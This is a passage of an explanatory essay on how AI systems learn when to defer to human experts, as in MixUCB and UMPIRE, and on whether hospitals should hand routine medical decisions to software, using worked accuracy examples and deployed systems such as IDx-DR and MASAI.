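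Montreuil and colleagues prove that a natural method for learning the two choices, which multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information, can pick the wrong expert. Suppose one expert costs 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, because the information is expensive, while another costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without extra information. But one version of the method effectively rates an expert with costs $u$ and $v$ at $2\sqrt{uv}$, where lower is better, which gives 0.6 for the first expert and 0.4 for the second. The first expert rates worse because the formula includes the 0.90 cost of an option nobody would use.

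### Learning the division from old decisions

Hospital records rarely contain everything that standard training requires. They usually include only the result of the treatment the doctor chose, which is called bandit feedback. Gao and colleagues use such records to learn how to divide cases between the system and a person. They learn this offline, before the system is in use, so "bandit feedback" in their title refers to the data and not to a live experiment.

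For a past case with action $a$ and reward $r$, let $d(x)$ be the probability that the router sends such a case to a person, $C$ the cost of her time, $\pi(a \mid x)$ the probability that the new program would take the recorded action, and $\hat\pi_0(a \mid x)$ the estimated probability that the people in the records took it. The method maximises the sum over past cases of

$$d(x)\,(r - C) + (1 - d(x))\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,r.$$

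The fraction corrects for the choices people made. If doctors gave a drug to a quarter of similar patients and the program would give it to all of them, each treated patient's result counts four times.

This correction fails if the doctors chose the drug for reasons missing from the record, since the treated patients then differ from the others in ways the program can't detect. Gao and colleagues therefore assume that people have no such private information. This assumption is doubtful in medicine, and they leave cases where it is false to future work.

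In one test, five crowdworkers had labelled each item, with accuracies from 64% to 93%. On about 300 test items, a randomly chosen worker scored 250 points on average and the algorithm alone scored 231. With no penalty for using human time, a router that chose between the algorithm and a random worker also scored 250, no better than the random worker alone. A personalised router, which could choose which worker to ask, scored 270 and never sent anything to the weakest one, but the best worker alone would have scored about 279. With a penalty of 0.1 per human decision, the personalised router scored 245 and the algorithm 231. At 0.3, consulting people was no longer worthwhile. In this system, whichever person or algorithm receives a case makes the final decision.

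### Asking a person when unsure

*Online Decision Mediation*, by Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, studies a mediating program that reviews decisions a person has already made, such as a junior doctor's diagnoses of early Alzheimer's disease. For each patient, the program accepts the doctor's diagnosis, replaces it with its own, or asks a senior expert. Replacing the diagnosis carries a small penalty, and asking the expert carries a larger one. The program learns the correct answer only when it asks the expert.

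A simple mediator picks the option with the lowest immediate expected loss. Suppose a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1, replacing a diagnosis adds a penalty of 0.1, and asking has a penalty of 0.3 (an invented figure). The junior doctor's diagnosis is "normal", but the mediator puts the chance of "normal" at 30% and of "mildly impaired" at 65%. Accepting her diagnosis has an expected loss of 0.70, replacing it with "mildly impaired" 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45, and asking 0.30, so the mediator asks. If it were 85% sure of mild impairment, the expected loss from replacing would be only 0.25, and it would replace her diagnosis.

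The weakness of this rule is that a program that is confidently wrong never consults an expert, so it gets no feedback to correct it. Ordinary bandit exploration doesn't help much, because most options produce no feedback. Jarrett and colleagues' method, UMPIRE, makes the program more likely to consult an expert when the answer would improve its model. It draws many plausible versions of the model and checks whether they disagree. If half of them give one diagnosis a 90% probability and half give another diagnosis 90%, an expert's answer would show which half to trust. If they all give each diagnosis 50%, the case itself is uncertain, and UMPIRE is no more likely to consult an expert than under the original rule.

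In simulated runs of 2,000 Alzheimer's patients, UMPIRE wrongly accepted 90 diagnoses on average, compared with 305 for the simple rule and 128 for the next-best method. The simulation produced the junior doctor's errors by randomly altering the correct answer with a probability of one half, which is a poor model of how real clinicians make mistakes.

It is unclear who has final authority here. In the mathematics, the program's choice determines which diagnosis stands. But Jarrett and colleagues write that responsibility must often fall on a person, and in their other examples the program only recommends that someone look again. If the junior doctor may refuse the program's choice, the program is only advising her, and the results no longer apply directly because they don't account for whether she follows its advice.

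In *MixUCB*, Su, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) describe a system that, for safety, acts alone only when its uncertainty about an action's reward is low enough. For each case, the system calculates the highest and lowest plausible reward of every action and picks the action whose highest plausible reward is largest. If the gap between that action's two values is at least a threshold $\Delta$, the system asks an expert and carries out the expert's choice. Otherwise it takes the action it picked.

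Suppose treatment A has a success rate somewhere between 70% and 85% and treatment B between 60% and 80%. The system picks A. Even if B turned out to work 80% of the time and A only 70%, the loss would be 10 points, and it could never exceed the 15-point width of A's own range. Su and colleagues prove that the system therefore never acts alone on a choice more than $\Delta$ worse than the best, provided that the ranges contain the true values and reward is a weighted sum of the case's features. The number of questions is at most of order

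$$\frac{d^2 \log T}{\Delta^2}$$

for $d$ features and $T$ cases. Halving the threshold can quadruple the number of questions, but the total grows very slowly with the number of patients.

The guarantee weakens as the threshold $\Delta$ rises. In the two medical tests, Su and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 0.625 on a scale where a correct diagnosis scores 1, so the system could act alone on a choice 62.5 percentage points less likely to be right than the best one. Results against LinUCB, which never asks anyone, were mixed. On synthetic data with a simulated expert who often chose badly, the two versions of MixUCB that follow the expert's choice earned less reward than LinUCB. They earned more on the medical data, but there the simulated expert always gave the true diagnosis.

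The method can learn from the expert's choice without data on the patient's outcome, because it assumes that experts choose better actions more often. That assumption takes into account only the features available to the system. If a doctor orders a scan because of something she noticed at the bedside, the system would learn to order scans for every patient with a similar record.

A system can consult a person without giving her any authority. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the system gets an expert's answer, corrects it and issues the result. If a forecaster always predicts temperatures two degrees too high, the system learns to subtract two. On a ward, this would reverse the advice-only setting, with the doctor advising and the machine deciding.

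### Changing experts and long queues

Clinicians work shifts, so a router can't assume that the best person is available. In Dang and colleagues' version, each round brings a case and a list of the experts on duty. The system either answers the case itself or picks one of them to decide. It then learns whether the answer was right, but not what anyone else would have said.

Their algorithm's regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, so a hundredfold increase in cases raises the bound about 22-fold. The $\sqrt{T}$ bound that Bordt and von Luxburg give for a single fixed person would rise tenfold. Dang and colleagues also reach $\sqrt{T}$, but only if one option has nearly all of the total score on every case. A diagnosis scores its probability of being right, and an expert scores her accuracy minus her fee. With 10,000 cases, one option needs 99% of the total. On the ward's typical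 patients, the two possible diagnoses score 0.95 and 0.05 and the doctor scores 0.85, so the leading option has only 51%. The diagnoses' scores always add up to 1 and no expert can score more than 1, so no expert can have more than half the total. The condition therefore holds only when the machine is almost certain and the available experts score close to zero, and in those cases nobody would need to defer. Dang and colleagues describe it as a theoretical regime and don't claim that their test data satisfy it.

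The exploration would also be hard to accept in a hospital because, although choosing an expert at random is tolerable, the system would sometimes choose a diagnosis at random. Under the schedule in the general proof, it would choose at random in about 148 of its first 1,000 cases, from all the diagnoses as well as the experts on duty.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study experts who have too little time to answer every query. A language model answers each query and reports one of several confidence levels. The system either issues that answer or puts the query in a queue for an expert, who they assume is always right. The best rule is to defer when the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below a threshold, which falls as the queue grows. In the ward, the machine is right about atypical patients 65% of the time. If the threshold were 75%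 with nobody waiting and 55% with six people waiting (invented figures), these patients would see the doctor on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

This may minimise total loss, but it is awkward to defend to the patient, whose chance of a human decision depends on who else fell ill that morning. The answers the system issues are final, and nobody checks them.

The system learns its own accuracy only from the queries it defers, once the expert has answered them. An early run of lucky answers could therefore lead it to stop deferring, which would also end the feedback needed to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that fits the data, so it keeps deferring until it has good evidence of its accuracy. Its worst-case regret grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of confidence levels and the number of queries,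 and they prove that no algorithm can do much better.

| Method | What the system learns from | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Old human decisions and their results | Whoever receives the case |
| Jarrett and colleagues | The senior expert's answers | Formally the program, unless it only recommends |
| Su and colleagues | Results of its own actions, and the expert's choices | The expert when asked, otherwise the system |
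| Dang and colleagues | The result of the selected option | Whoever the system selects |
| Saketos and colleagues | The experts' answers, after a wait | The expert on queued cases, otherwise the system |

### Is the machine better than the advised doctor?

The argument for delegation rests on four premises: the machine does better than the advised person on some cases, the hospital can recognise those cases beforehand, removing the person loses no information that would have changed the decision, and somebody is accountable for the result.

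If a doctor could have had the machine's advice, the machine should be compared with the advised doctor, though people often defend the claim that the machine is better by comparing it with an unaided one. The advised doctor does better than the machine only if she corrects more of its errors than she introduces. On the original ward, with 500 typical patients, she corrects about four of the machine's 25 errors and changes about 14 of its 475 right answers to wrong ones, so she gets 465 right and the machine gets 475.

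Now suppose she is better at judging the advice, and on typical cases corrects 15 of the 25 errors without changing any right answers. She then gets 490 typical cases right. With her usual 425 atypical ones, selective advice yields 915 correct decisions, compared with 900 for delegation. Delegation does better again if she also changes more than 15 right answers, or about 3% of them, to wrong ones.

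We can use the same comparison to choose among all the arrangements. For each kind of case, let $d$ be the accuracy of the doctor alone, $m$ the accuracy of the machine alone, and $a$ the accuracy of the doctor with advice.

| Arrangement | Accuracy on each kind of case | No arrangement does better if |
|---|---|---|
| Always-shown advice | $a$ | $a$ is the highest of the three everywhere |
| Selective advice | the larger of $a$ and $d$ | $m$ is nowhere higher than both $a$ and $d$ |
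| Learning to defer | the larger of $m$ and $d$ | $a$ is nowhere higher than both $m$ and $d$ |
| Full automation | $m$ | $m$ is the highest of the three everywhere |

If the machine alone is best on some cases and the advised doctor is best on others, a mixture of the two does better than all four. A hospital that had to choose between selective advice and delegation would then add up the differences between them over all its patients.

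The objection to this premise is that better training, clearer screens or feedback on past cases might turn the doctor who gets 465 right into one who gets 490 right, so a hospital that delegates after one disappointing trial may be giving up too early. But the standard she has to meet rises as the machine improves. When the machine is right 95% of the time, it gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so to improve on its accuracy she must correct its errors at more than 19 times the rate at which she overturns its right answers. When it is right 99% of the time, she must do so at more than 99 times the rate. Few overseers can tell errors from right answers that well, particularly if they rarely see an error.

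The doctor's time also matters. At five minutes each, reviewing the 500 typical cases in the favourable example takes her about 42 hours and prevents 15 errors. If she could use those hours to raise her accuracy on the atypical patients by more than three percentage points, delegation would be better after all. This is probably the most persuasive argument for delegation where doctors are scarce.

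### Can the hospital recognise the right cases?

A machine that is excellent on half its cases is of little use as a decider if nobody can tell which half, and its own confidence may not help identify them. Saketos and colleagues had two small language models answer each question in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, 20 times, and used the share of answers that agreed as a measure of confidence. When agreement was less than full, accuracy hardly varied with that share. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller 68%. A routing rule that treated the scores as accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm in the test.

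The same measure was informative on mathematics questions, so confidence scores don't always fail, and larger models may do better. A hospital can also define the delegated cases without using the machine's confidence. It might choose routine follow-ups in patients under 60 with no other illness, for instance, and then measure how often the machine is right about them.

But the measurements go out of date. Under selective advice, the doctor still sees every patient and may notice that the machine has become worse, but under delegation somebody has to check. Suppose the ward audits a random 5% of the typical cases, or 25 per 1,000 patients. It would take about 50 audited cases, and therefore about 2,000 patients, to detect that the machine's error rate had risen from 5% to 15%, the point at which delegating no longer has any advantage. An audit also requires a reliable answer to compare with,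 and for some decisions nobody has one.

### What nobody notices

When the machine decides alone, nobody learns that the patient stopped taking her tablets. The router can't make up for this, because it uses the same record as the machine. It can send a doctor the cases that look unusual in the record, but it can't pick out those that look unusual only to someone who sees the patient. The 15 errors that the doctor corrects in the favourable example could be of this kind, involving patients about whom she knows something that the machine doesn't.

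One answer is to delegate a decision only when the data contain nearly everything relevant, as in grading a photograph. Another is to let a nurse or the patient return a case to the doctor. If they returned exactly those 15 patients' cases, and the doctor decided them with her usual 85% accuracy, the total would rise from 900 to about 913, nearly as many as under selective advice. She would also review 15 typical cases instead of 500. This is optimistic, because somebody has to notice the relevant fact and realise that it matters. But it suggests that asking a few good questions before the machine decides could help more than having a doctor sign off afterwards.

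### Who answers for a delegated decision?

Su and colleagues argue that involving people makes it clearer who is responsible, which is true for the cases that people decide. For the rest, the hospital could hold the manufacturer responsible for the program's accuracy and a named official responsible for the rule that sends cases to the program, and let patients appeal to a doctor. Even with these arrangements, the hospital can't delegate decisions that the law reserves for a person, as California and Illinois law does for some decisions.

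A right of appeal protects patients less than it seems to. Unlike a patient who doesn't get an operation, a patient whom a program wrongly declares healthy doesn't know that there is something to contest, and may find out only when the disease has progressed. When a program can declare patients healthy, random audits protect them better.

Delegation also makes it misleading to compare the machine's accuracy with the people's, because the machine decides only the cases it handles well. On the ward, the machine would be right for 95% of its patients and the doctor for 85% of hers. A manager might conclude from these figures that the machine should take over the doctor's patients too, but that would reduce the number of correct decisions from 900 to 800.

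### Systems already in use

Software already makes a few medical decisions without a clinician. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy in a general practice, with no eye specialist present. It either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year. The trial behind the authorisation (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The program detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 of the other 900. A specialist would examine everyone it referred, so in practice its decision is final only for the patients it clears. It doesn't look for other eye diseases.

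Utah announced a pilot in January 2026 in which the company Doctronic uses software to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. The pilot excludes drugs for pain and ADHD, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software works alone. Renewals suit delegation better than first prescriptions because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But 250 reviews are too few to rule out rare harms. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The record may also lack the facts that matter most, such as a new side effect or a pregnancy, unless the software collects them from the patient.

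Software can save doctors' time without deciding any case. In Sweden's breast-screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software scored each scan, and only the highest-scoring scans went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that this reduced readings by 44% in a trial of about 80,000 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. A later analysis found no increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings, with 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.

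The program determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, but a radiologist still decided whether to recall the woman. The radiologists could also see the program's scores, so they may have found the extra cancers because of this advice, the way the program assigned readers, or both.
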